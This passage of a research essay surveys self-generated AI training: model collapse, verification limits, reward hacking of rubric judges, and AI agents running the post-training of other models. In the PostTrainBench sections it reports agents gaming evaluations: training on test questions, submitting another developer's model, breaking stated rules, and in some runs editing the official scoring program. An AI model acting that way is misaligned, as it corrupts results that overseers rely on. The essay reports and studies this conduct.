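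The difference can shrink towards zero even if the share of real data does too. If the share is one half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the difference after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of what it was at the start. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, at least half of the difference always remains. When the data are sampled, the samples must also grow quickly enough to make up for the shrinking share of real text. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject as too strong the claim that every generation needs some minimum share of real data.

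Real data prevents collapse in this calculation by pulling the model back towards the real text. It doesn't take the model beyond that text, so the result addresses the fear of decline but doesn't support the case for takeoff.

The proof also assumes that nothing selects the better outputs. If a checker does, the successor learns from a different and possibly better distribution than the one its predecessor produced. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and don't regard self-play in chess, or theorem proving with a sound verifier, as closed in the sense the proof requires, even when the system writes all of its own training material. They say in their subtitle that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, but they define that term broadly enough to include a neural network that proposes programs and tests them. The proof is a strong objection to pure self-imitation, which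 few people now propose as a route to takeoff.

### Whether a closed system can gain information

A more general objection is that a closed system has nothing new to learn from. It rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If *M* is some unknown fact, *D* is all the data that a system has, and *Y* is anything the system computes from the data, then

*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*),

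where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the system thinks, its conclusions can't reveal more about the world than its data already did.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the time that thinking takes. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in which one position holds a mark. If the list has 1,024 positions, the full list provides 10 bits of information about where the mark is. A learner with time to inspect only half of the positions gets 5.5 bits on average. With more time, it could get all 10 from the same list.

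Mathematics is an extreme case. Every mathematical result follows from the axioms, so a proof adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet mathematicians may need centuries to find one. Sharpening similarly turns knowledge that a model could reach only through a long search into answers it gives at once. Wilson and colleagues' experiments point to another route, in which what a model knows about some problems can improve its answers to others.

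With an outside checker, the system is no longer limited to its own data. A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information, but it can settle a question that the model would have got wrong. Some checkers mainly save the model computation. For example, a proof verifier applies, without error, rules that the model may already know. A laboratory measurement can provide information that the model could not get from any amount of computation.

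The argument therefore rules out only a closed system learning facts that are absent from its data, as the trivia results show on a small scale. The system could still become much better at mathematics, or at anything else that follows from that data. The argument also doesn't establish how much useful knowledge remains implicit in a model trained on much of the internet, which would determine how far self-judged training could go.

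### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning in general, including training on true answers, gives models new abilities or mostly helps them find solutions they could already produce occasionally. The evidence usually comes from a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts (its pass@1). It has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) and a 92% chance in 256 (pass@256). If training raises pass@1 to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. When pass@*k* improves much more at small *k* than at large *k*, this therefore suggests that training has made existing abilities more reliable.

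Qi and colleagues found that self-judged training raised pass@1 and left pass@32 almost unchanged. Song and colleagues found that with each round, pass@k rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*. They suggest that the model fails to recognise some rare but correct answers, so training makes them rarer still. If so, the model becomes more reliable on most problems while losing its chance of solving a few others.

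Researchers disagree about whether training on true answers can extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could already do. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on each side. Wu and colleagues' *The Invisible Leash* is subtitled "Why RLVR may not escape its origin", where RLVR means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* claims in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

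Later results give some support to the more optimistic side. In the Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues, self-play proved some theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never did, although self-play made more attempts. Wilson and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with majority voting, in which the model's average accuracy after training was higher than the accuracy of its majority answers before training. Training can't have done this just by making the model give its original majority answers more often. But the right answers may still have been among the original model's attempts, so neither result proves that the ability was new.

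Pass@k is an imperfect way to settle the question, partly because it rewards guessing. A Knights and Knaves puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 99% of the time. A high score at large *k* can therefore make the original model look more capable than it is.

The distinction may also matter less for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task in about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. The model could already do every step, but in practice it can now complete a task that it couldn't before. It could then attempt longer tasks and learn from those, provided there is some way to tell which attempts succeeded.

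## Which kinds of work are open to self-generated training?

The rules of chess determine who won as soon as a game ends, but it can take years to find out whether a research programme was a good idea. Most evidence for self-generated training comes from mathematics and programming, which are closer to chess because results can often be checked quickly. How far the method could go depends on how much other work resembles these two fields, and on whether skills learned in them carry over to work that doesn't.

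### Four tests

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and the checker can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

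Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. If someone first prepares an answer key or a good set of software tests, every later check is quick.

Wei's properties all concern the checker. Self-generated training also needs a supply of tasks and, as Schaul argues, experience that covers everything the system is meant to be good at. The history of self-driving cars shows that practice has to be safe as well. A kind of work is therefore open to self-generated training if it passes four tests:

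1. The system can produce new tasks without people.
2. A checker can judge the answers cheaply, quickly and faithfully.
3. The tasks cover the abilities that matter in the real work.
4. The system can fail many times without doing harm.

The ratings below are rough, because every kind of work includes some tasks that are easier to check than others.

| Work | Checker | Makes its own tasks? | Good check? | Covers what matters? | Safe to repeat? |
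|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Proof verifier | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Programming | Running the code | Yes | Quick but incomplete | Partly | Yes, in isolation |
| Speeding up AI code | Timer and output tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a narrow goal | Yes, in isolation |
| Factual questions | Outside records or the model's memory | Yes | Only with records | Partly | Yes |
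| Writing and advice | Another model | Yes | Quick but easy to exploit | Partly | Yes, before release |
| Computer use | Program that inspects the result | Partly | For simple tasks | Partly | In copies of software |
| Laboratory science | Experiment | Yes | Often slow and costly | Partly | Depends on the field |
| Robotics | Simulator or real trial | In simulation | Quick or faithful, rarely both | Partly | In simulation |
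| Long projects | Eventual outcome | With difficulty | No | Rarely | Rarely |

### Games, proofs and programs

Board games meet every criterion, as AlphaZero showed, but skill at a game is useful only in that game. A proof verifier is almost as good a checker as the rules of chess, but it doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so the proposer in the Lean experiments ended up writing useless ones.

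In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learns to find examples that disprove mathematical claims, and a program checks each one. Reinforcement learning improved the model in every branch of mathematics tested. Its score in real analysis doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although that branch supplied only 6.7% of the training problems.

Absolute Zero and EvoTD showed that models can write useful exercises in programming, where the checker runs the code. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. A program can pass them all and still be insecure or hard to maintain, which may help explain why software maintainers would reject many of the solutions automatic graders accept.

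A faster version of existing code is easier to check, because the old version supplies the right answers. A program confirms that the outputs match and measures the running time. Google's AlphaEvolve uses automatic scores like these. A language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. It found faster ways to multiply matrices, improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, and simplified circuits in its AI chips. A survey by Chen and colleagues calls AlphaEvolve the clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

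AlphaEvolve also avoids the question of whether a skill carries over to other problems. As Wei points out, if a single problem is valuable enough, it doesn't matter if a system learns to solve only that one. The search helps the next model by making computing faster or cheaper, but it doesn't by itself improve the underlying language model, and there is a limit to how fast any given piece of code can run.

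### Factual questions

Published records can settle many factual questions, but in a closed system a model can check its answers only against its own memory. Song and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing by checking their own answers to trivia questions. A later study suggests that the gain from self-checking depends on how well the model has learned the fact.

In *The Future of Facts*, Tim Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to recall the facts and judge proposed answers. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while judgement declined more slowly.

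The researchers also changed some of the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models then gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. This could also happen outside the experiment, because people who report a new fact rarely add that the old one is no longer true.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model, showed a similar gap. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong score for the same game, the chance that it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one is 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%.

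If the model could reject its own wrong answers as reliably as it rejected the wrong scores that the researchers supplied, it would accept 40 of every 50 right answers and 6 of every 50 wrong ones. If half its answers were right, 87% of those it accepted would be right. Its own mistakes are probably harder to reject, because it checks them using the same faulty memory that produced them. That may be why Song and colleagues found so little improvement.

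Even a good judge of facts could only bring out what the model had already partly learned. In one study, more reasoning didn't meaningfully improve the leading models' recall or overall judgement. The models weren't fully reliable on winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, for any year the study covered.

### Writing and advice judged by a model

There is no record to check an essay's quality against, so the checker is usually another model. Tim Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to its own even when it can't write as well. If so, training on the model's own judgements could in principle improve its writing.

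*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea. The system has the usual proposer and solver, plus a judge that scores the answers and, unusually, also learns. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or badly formatted tasks. The solver then trains on the tasks where the scores of its answers vary most.

If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it might reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers in which one ought to be better because of how the system made it:

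- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer built up from smaller parts counts as better than the solver's single attempt. The proposer divides the task, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results.

Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, checked these assumptions. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first, but in only about 66% later, when the tasks had become hard for both. The combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, more than half from the fourth round on, and eventually 70–80%. The judge therefore learned from many wrong labels early on, but the solver still improved.

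Over ten rounds, a model with four billion weights gained 11.2 points on average on three tests of open-ended work, and 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers. When the judge didn't learn, progress levelled off after about three rounds, and the model finished 4.4 points lower on the open-ended tests. R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, gained only 3.1 points on those tests.

J-Zero is the best evidence here that self-generated training can improve work with no single right answer. Its score on AlpacaEval, a broad test of everyday requests, rose from 6.2 to 28.6, but its score on a harder set of creative writing tasks rose only from 0.9 to 2.2. AI judges also score these tests, so part of the improvement may be a closer match to what such judges rate highly. The system's own judge started as an existing reward model, so the training relied on outside information about what people like.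 Chu and colleagues tested only models with up to eight billion weights, and they ran only ten rounds, which is too few to show where progress would stop.

### Scoring by written criteria

Another way to score open-ended work is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each task. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total possible. If a medical answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points but misses one worth 2, its reward is 0.8.

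Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they used three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

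The strong judge did much better but didn't eliminate the problem. Before training, it agreed with the leading models on about 92% of criteria. During training, the leading models still rejected 15–28% of the criteria it newly marked as met, although this share didn't grow. Both judges mistakenly gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims that an answer only implied, and for material on roughly the right topic.

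A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. After training with the strong judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models add filler to satisfy criteria for completeness.

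*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model can raise its score by exploiting the bias without improving its work. Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. To counter such claims, *OPD Before RL* (2026) tells the judge to ignore them and to quote supporting text from the answer for each criterion about content.

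Rubrics can also stop being informative. *OPD Before RL* reports that one trained model earned full marks on all eight of its answers for 41.2% of prompts. The rubric scores for those prompts give the model nothing to learn from, even if some of the answers are better than others. J-Zero with a fixed judge seems to have stalled for much the same reason.

Researchers often use a stronger judge to detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers every 20 training steps with a stronger model from another family and looks for a growing gap between the two sets of scores. But a company training the most capable model in the world may have no stronger judge.

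Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrank as the model improved by the leading judges' standard, and it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the judges' scores peaked. The measure can therefore suggest when to stop training, though it doesn't show what is missing from the rubric.

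Even a little outside checking may help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the run, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

### Computers, laboratories and robots

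An AI agent can learn to use office software by practising on a copy. A program checks the result, such as whether the right meeting appears in a calendar. This works for simple tasks, but the program can't determine whether a presentation is persuasive. The copies are also expensive, and experts build many of them.

Agent0, a recent system, removes some of the human work by having one agent set tasks and another use tools to solve them, with no outside data. In tests by Ye and colleagues, it raised the average score of a model with eight billion weights from 28.5 to 33.5. Those tests covered coding and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

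In laboratory science, experiments check the answers, but they may be slow, expensive or noisy. They may also confirm an answer without confirming the explanation for it. Chen and colleagues cite AI agents that rediscovered results in simulated physics but defended mechanisms that their own data contradicted. A checker that scored only the final answer would have rewarded them.

Robots can be trained in simulation, which is quick and safe but can be inaccurate, or in real trials, which are slow. Some researchers have tried to get faster feedback by using a model that processes images and text to criticise a robot's social behaviour. This avoids waiting for people to react, but it has the weaknesses of using a model as a judge.

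Long projects are the hardest to train on. The outcome of a two-year project depends on thousands of decisions and some luck, so success or failure is weak evidence about any one of them. Smaller milestones give faster feedback. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known result that rewarding a model's individual steps can work better than rewarding its final answers, but people had to label the steps. They also cite evidence that automated research systems can get better over repeated projects without building up any knowledge of research methods.

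### What delay costs

Slow feedback matters most when each trial depends on the result of the last. The table assumes that trials run continuously.

| Time for each trial | Successive trials in a year | Time for 20 successive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second check | About 3.2 million | Just over 3 minutes |
| 10-hour training run | 876 | About 8 days |
| Three-month study | 4 | 5 years |

A laboratory with more equipment can run many trials at once, but this helps only if the trials don't depend on each other's results. Running a thousand three-month studies at a time would produce 4,000 results a year, but only four chances a year to use the results of one round in the next.

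Suppose a design involves six choices with ten options each, and researchers can judge each choice only after settling the one before. If they test ten options at a time in three-month studies, they find the best design after six rounds, or 18 months. To finish in one round, they would have to test all one million combinations.

Researchers can often replace a slow test with a quicker one. They might train a small model for ten minutes instead of a large one for weeks, which would allow 52,560 successive trials a year. The quick test is useful only as far as it predicts the result of the slow one, so researchers may gain speed but lose accuracy.

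### Which parts of AI research pass

**Faster code** passes all four tests. The system can measure its own results in seconds or minutes, and AlphaEvolve's contributions are already in use.

Tuning the settings for a training run mostly meets the conditions for self-generated training. A program can measure the trained model's prediction error, and a failed run usually wastes only computing time. The main weakness is coverage, because the best settings for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

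**Data design** partly qualifies. Researchers can judge a set of training data by training a model on it and testing the result, though this takes longer than checking code. Yang and colleagues cite two examples. In one, using a model to filter web pages helped a language model with seven billion weights match strong results on a broad knowledge test with 40% less computing power. In the other, a system that chose which pages to collect achieved more than 95% of the best possible performance while visiting only 21% of the pages. These tests measure known abilities, so they are less useful for judging what data would teach a new one.

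**Choosing research questions** fails the checking test because the value of a question may not become clear for years. Chen and colleagues' SoundnessBench tests a narrower skill, judging whether a research proposal is sound. It contains 1,099 proposals based on papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals and weren't reliable enough to screen them on their own.

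Better judgement of proposals would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish this judgement from the ability to come up with worthwhile questions and to notice when a question is no longer worth asking. A system can make steady, real progress on a question that no longer matters, and its scores would not reveal the problem.

**Judging a general model** is also not open to self-generated training. A test can measure one ability quickly, but a general model has to be accurate, useful and safe in countless situations. The rubric experiments show that an answer can improve on every listed criterion and still get worse overall. Developers face the same problem on a much larger scale, and some faults appear only when many people use a model.

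AI systems can therefore practise most of the work of carrying out AI research, but much less of the judgement needed to direct it. Practising the easier parts would still be enough for self-improvement to begin if it also made the systems better at the harder parts.

### Whether skills carry over

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of work. One was a Qwen base model with 14 billion weights, and the other was a Gemma model with 12 billion weights that had already gone through post-training. The table gives some of their scores before and after the mathematics training.

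| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Competition programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
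| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Both models improved at competition mathematics but got worse at following instructions and recognising false statements. Qwen got better at programming, science and planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its programming score further, to 30.2, but lowered its tool-use score to 20.6.

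Cheng and colleagues explain this by the methods that a model uses. Training on mathematics makes some ways of solving problems more common and others rarer. Another task benefits if it needs the favoured methods and suffers if it needs the neglected ones. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that

success after training = *P*(favoured methods that work) / *P*(all favoured methods),

where *P* is how often the original model used those methods on the new task. The formula assumes that the model always carries out its chosen method correctly.

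The same training can increase a model's success on one new task and reduce it on another. Suppose a model originally uses method A on 60% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 10%. Training favours A and B and eliminates C, so the model now uses A on 67% of attempts and B on 33%. If only B works on the new task, success rises from 30% to 33%. If both B and C work, it falls from 40% to 33%. If only C works, it falls from 10% to zero.

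Real training was less extreme. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct methods per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question, so training also led it to use methods that had been rare or absent.

Some experiments found benefits beyond the tasks used for training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that after a pre-trained model with seven billion weights was trained only on logic puzzles, the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Ye and colleagues found that EvoTD's coding exercises also improved scores on general tests, mostly in subjects close to science and engineering. In the counterexample study, reinforcement learning raised the score on school mathematics from 0.83 to 0.88, while imitating worked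 examples didn't help.

Skills transfer more easily in some directions than others, though. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small model got better at mathematics after training in any of four areas, including puzzles. Its science score improved somewhat, but it got much better at logic and puzzles only when trained on them. Models learn a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so many kinds of practice may help to bring it out. Even if so, it doesn't follow that practice in mathematics brings out skills the model has barely learned.

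Mastering a task also doesn't guarantee that the skill will be useful elsewhere. *Reasoning Core* (2026) trained a very small model on 95 separate reasoning tasks. The tasks it mastered completely transferred no better than the others, and the best transfer came from tasks it had only partly learned. Grid and board puzzles such as sudoku were especially poor preparation for a broad reasoning test. These results may not hold for larger models, but they suggest that being easy to check isn't a good enough reason to choose a task.

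The experiments provide evidence that skills transfer between kinds of reasoning that share methods. They provide much less evidence of transfer to tool use or following instructions, and none of them tests whether solving mathematics problems teaches a model to choose research questions or run a long project. All the models studied are much smaller than the leading ones, which may transfer skills more broadly.

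### The smallest set of domains

If the goal is a superhuman theorem prover, the closed loop only has to work in formal mathematics. To reach general ability, it would need either good checks for nearly all digital work, including writing, advice and long projects, or much broader transfer than these experiments found. J-Zero makes such checks more plausible, but the rubric experiments show that a model's score can easily rise while its work gets worse.

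Reed, Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with AI that could learn most human occupations. Such AI would need experience of the physical world and of how people and institutions respond, as well as of digital work. Slow feedback in those areas could delay the spread of AI without preventing faster AI research, unless further progress needed many more chips.

Self-generated training has to work in the fewest domains if AI-run research is what starts self-improvement. Tom Davidson's argument requires AI systems to become good at AI research first, and they can already practice much of that work. People could keep choosing the questions and judging the finished models, as Anthropic suggests. To run the process alone, AI systems would also have to learn those two skills, and self-generated training currently has no good way to check either one.

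## Can AI agents run the training of other models?

AI agents can post-train a small language model without human help, and on a few narrow tests the resulting models beat the versions the developers released. The agents are much worse at abandoning an approach that has stopped working. They often succeed when researchers give them a fixed score to raise, but in a small trial with open research questions, experts rejected their results.

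R-Zero and Absolute Zero write their own exercises, but engineers designed and ran the training. Newer experiments give that job to an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, edit files and search the web.

### Ten hours and one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely used test of this ability. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one high-end processor, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one named test. It starts without training data or code, so it has to find or write the data, choose a training method, fix whatever breaks and submit a finished model.

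Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing and health advice. In function calling, the model has to write a correct command for another program. Agents may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. An AI judge looks for violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

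The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (developer's score − base score),

where the developer's score belongs to the version that the model's developer released after its own post-training. On GSM8K the difference is 66.6 points and on GPQA it is 27.7, so a point on GPQA counts 2.4 times as much. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The overall score therefore converts directly into the average share of the gap that an agent has closed.

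| Who did the post-training | Score | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | 0% |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

*TrainExplorer* (2026) takes the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the benchmark's public results. Progress has been fast. About six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score.

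Part of the gap comes from formatting alone. Base models often lose points on questions they could answer correctly because their answers aren't in the format the scoring program expects. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, they score 8.5%, although random guessing would score 25%. An agent that only taught a model to guess in the right format would close 60% of the gap on that test. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 points overall fairly easily, mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. The latest agents have passed that level, so they have probably taught the models something more.

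The comparison with developers is also uneven. A developer's model has to handle all seven tests and many other uses, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. But developers use thousands of processor-hours, and the agent uses ten. The agents' best results are in function calling, where one agent trained Google's Gemma model to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The four models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on that test but only 7.5% in competition mathematics, where the developers' versions averaged 29%.

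### Training on the test

Some agents raised their scores by cheating. In one group of agents, Rank and colleagues counted 23 runs that the judge flagged for using test material. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, out of its 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data, and others copied them into sets of supposedly synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the test problems but changed nothing else.

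Other violations came after hours of failure. Kimi K2.5 submitted a developer's finished model instead of its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to write training data, then did so about four and a half hours later. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the text it could see.

Rank and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 points and no violations. But cheating also occurs with newer models. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found that results varied widely between runs or that the agents trained on test data. In some runs, Fable 5 also changed the official scoring program. The researchers used the older Opus 4.6 for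 their main experiments instead.

Cheating would be especially harmful in an unattended loop. If the loop kept whichever successor scored highest, it would favour models that had memorised the test, and each later round would build on them.

### Execution and strategy

Lim and colleagues distinguish two abilities, because a final score doesn't show why a run stopped improving. Execution means making a chosen plan work by fixing bugs, cleaning data and adjusting settings. Strategy means choosing the plan, which consists of the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages. For example, an agent changes its strategy when it switches from training the model to imitate worked answers to rewarding it for correct ones.

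They divide the distance between an agent's result and the best possible result in the same way:

total gap = (best possible score − best score with the chosen strategy) + (best score with the chosen strategy − actual score).

Suppose the ideal strategy could reach 70%, the agent's strategy could reach at most 55%, and the agent gets 50%. Better execution can recover only five of the missing 20 points, and the other 15 require a different strategy. In practice nobody knows the best possible scores, so this breakdown is more a way to think about the problem than something researchers can measure.

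Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench. They compared each training experiment with the next one in the same run and found a change of strategy in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, usually began by training all the model's weights on worked answers, while OpenAI's Codex usually began by training a small set of added weights. The agents spent most of their remaining time adjusting the strategy they had started with.

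The true rate of change may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could identify the source of the data in only 1,801 of the 4,344 experiments where it mattered. Those 1,801 experiments span about 1,400 of the comparisons, and the source changed in only 2.7% of those comparisons.

In 438 of the 1,338 runs, the agent never began training a model, so Lim and colleagues' description of the agents as reliable executors applies mainly to the other runs. Those runs averaged fewer than six experiments, which left few chances to change methods, and staying with a method that works can be sensible when time is short. Changing methods also had mixed results. One change roughly doubled a model's score on creative writing, while a similar change in another run made the model worse.

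### What would make an agent change course

To find out what the agents lacked, Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Opus 4.6 on a model with 1.7 billion weights.

The researchers first gave the agent a journal of its past experiments, a library of advice drawn from 908 technical documents, and an evaluator, a second copy of Opus 4.6 that reviewed each trained model. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the developer's version on three tests, up from 49%. It acted on all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

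In the programming run, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews, and the journal recorded that imitation had stopped helping. The agent wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 versions of the model by imitation. The 21 rejected suggestions therefore include many repeats of the same advice, and they all come from three runs. They are good evidence that the agent can ignore advice that another copy of the same model can give, but weak evidence of how often it does.

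More thinking didn't help much. In competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer out of 30, which could be chance.

Before training, a human reviewer asked the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. It did so competently, and even dropped a preparatory stage that turned out to be unnecessary. But it then stuck to reinforcement learning as firmly as it had stuck to imitation in other runs. It reached its best score early, then repeated attempts it had recorded in its journal as failures.

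Advice in the middle of a run worked better. For each test, the researchers returned to a point partway through one finished run and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. In separate trials from the same points, they asked it only to reconsider its strategy.

| | School mathematics | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, no instruction | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
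| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told which strategy to try | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Average of three other runs, no instruction | 77.3% | 62.8% | 1.7 of 30 |

A single instruction raised the school mathematics score by 17.4 points. When the agent was asked only to reconsider, it kept using imitation every time. So it needed someone to name an alternative, but could then carry it out without further help.

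The improvement is less impressive when compared with the bottom row, which gives the average for separate runs with the same journal, library and evaluator but no human instruction. In school mathematics, those runs did much better than the run with the instruction, and in programming they did equally well. The instruction may have improved unusually poor runs without raising what the agent can normally achieve. The researchers also chose when to give the instruction and which new strategy to suggest after seeing how the original runs turned out, which a supervisor in a real project can't do.

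### Building the missing step into the software

If agents rarely change strategy on their own, developers can write software that makes them consider doing so. One such system, TrainExplorer, starts each run by searching a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that suit the task. One agent then proposes a change, another carries it out, and a third compares the result with an earlier version. The system changes only one part of the process at a time, so the agents can tell which change affected the result.

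The model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench when run in TrainExplorer and 31.7 in Claude Code. *TrainExplorer* reports that its system changed strategy between consecutive experiments 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In tests on one base model, the overall score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning stage, and to 34.2 when the system could change several parts at once. These results are good evidence that much of the lock-in comes from how people set up the agent, and that better software can reduce it.

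The scores may be slightly too high, because TrainExplorer keeps whichever model did best in its own evaluations, and choosing the best of many favours models that did well partly by luck. Other agents on PostTrainBench can also run the scoring program as they work, so they may have a similar advantage.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead improves execution by turning the working habits of human engineers into fixed procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. For example, the agent has to inspect the test's format before it builds a data set, and write down a goal for each experiment. The overall score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 3.7-point gain for GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret, because Rank and colleagues had measured only 20.2 for the same model without these procedures,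 which is 3 points below the 23.2 reported here.

The procedures also seem to depend on one another. On one base model, the score was 32.6 with the full set, 26.7 with no procedures, and only 20.2 with every procedure except the one for training. Removing the evaluation procedure raised the share of failed evaluation attempts from 7.6% to 22.8%. Agents evidently still benefit from practical knowledge that people have to write down for them.

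*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent more closely with human engineers. The agent manages reinforcement learning, diagnoses problems and revises its own diagnostic tools. In mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, it matched or beat human-designed training set-ups that used the same data and code, with the biggest gain on long software tasks. How strongly this suggests that the agent can match experts depends on how hard people had worked on those set-ups.

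*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks, which is closer in scale to commercial work. The paper covers only one base model and one kind of task, and its only outside measure is a public leaderboard, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on other models.

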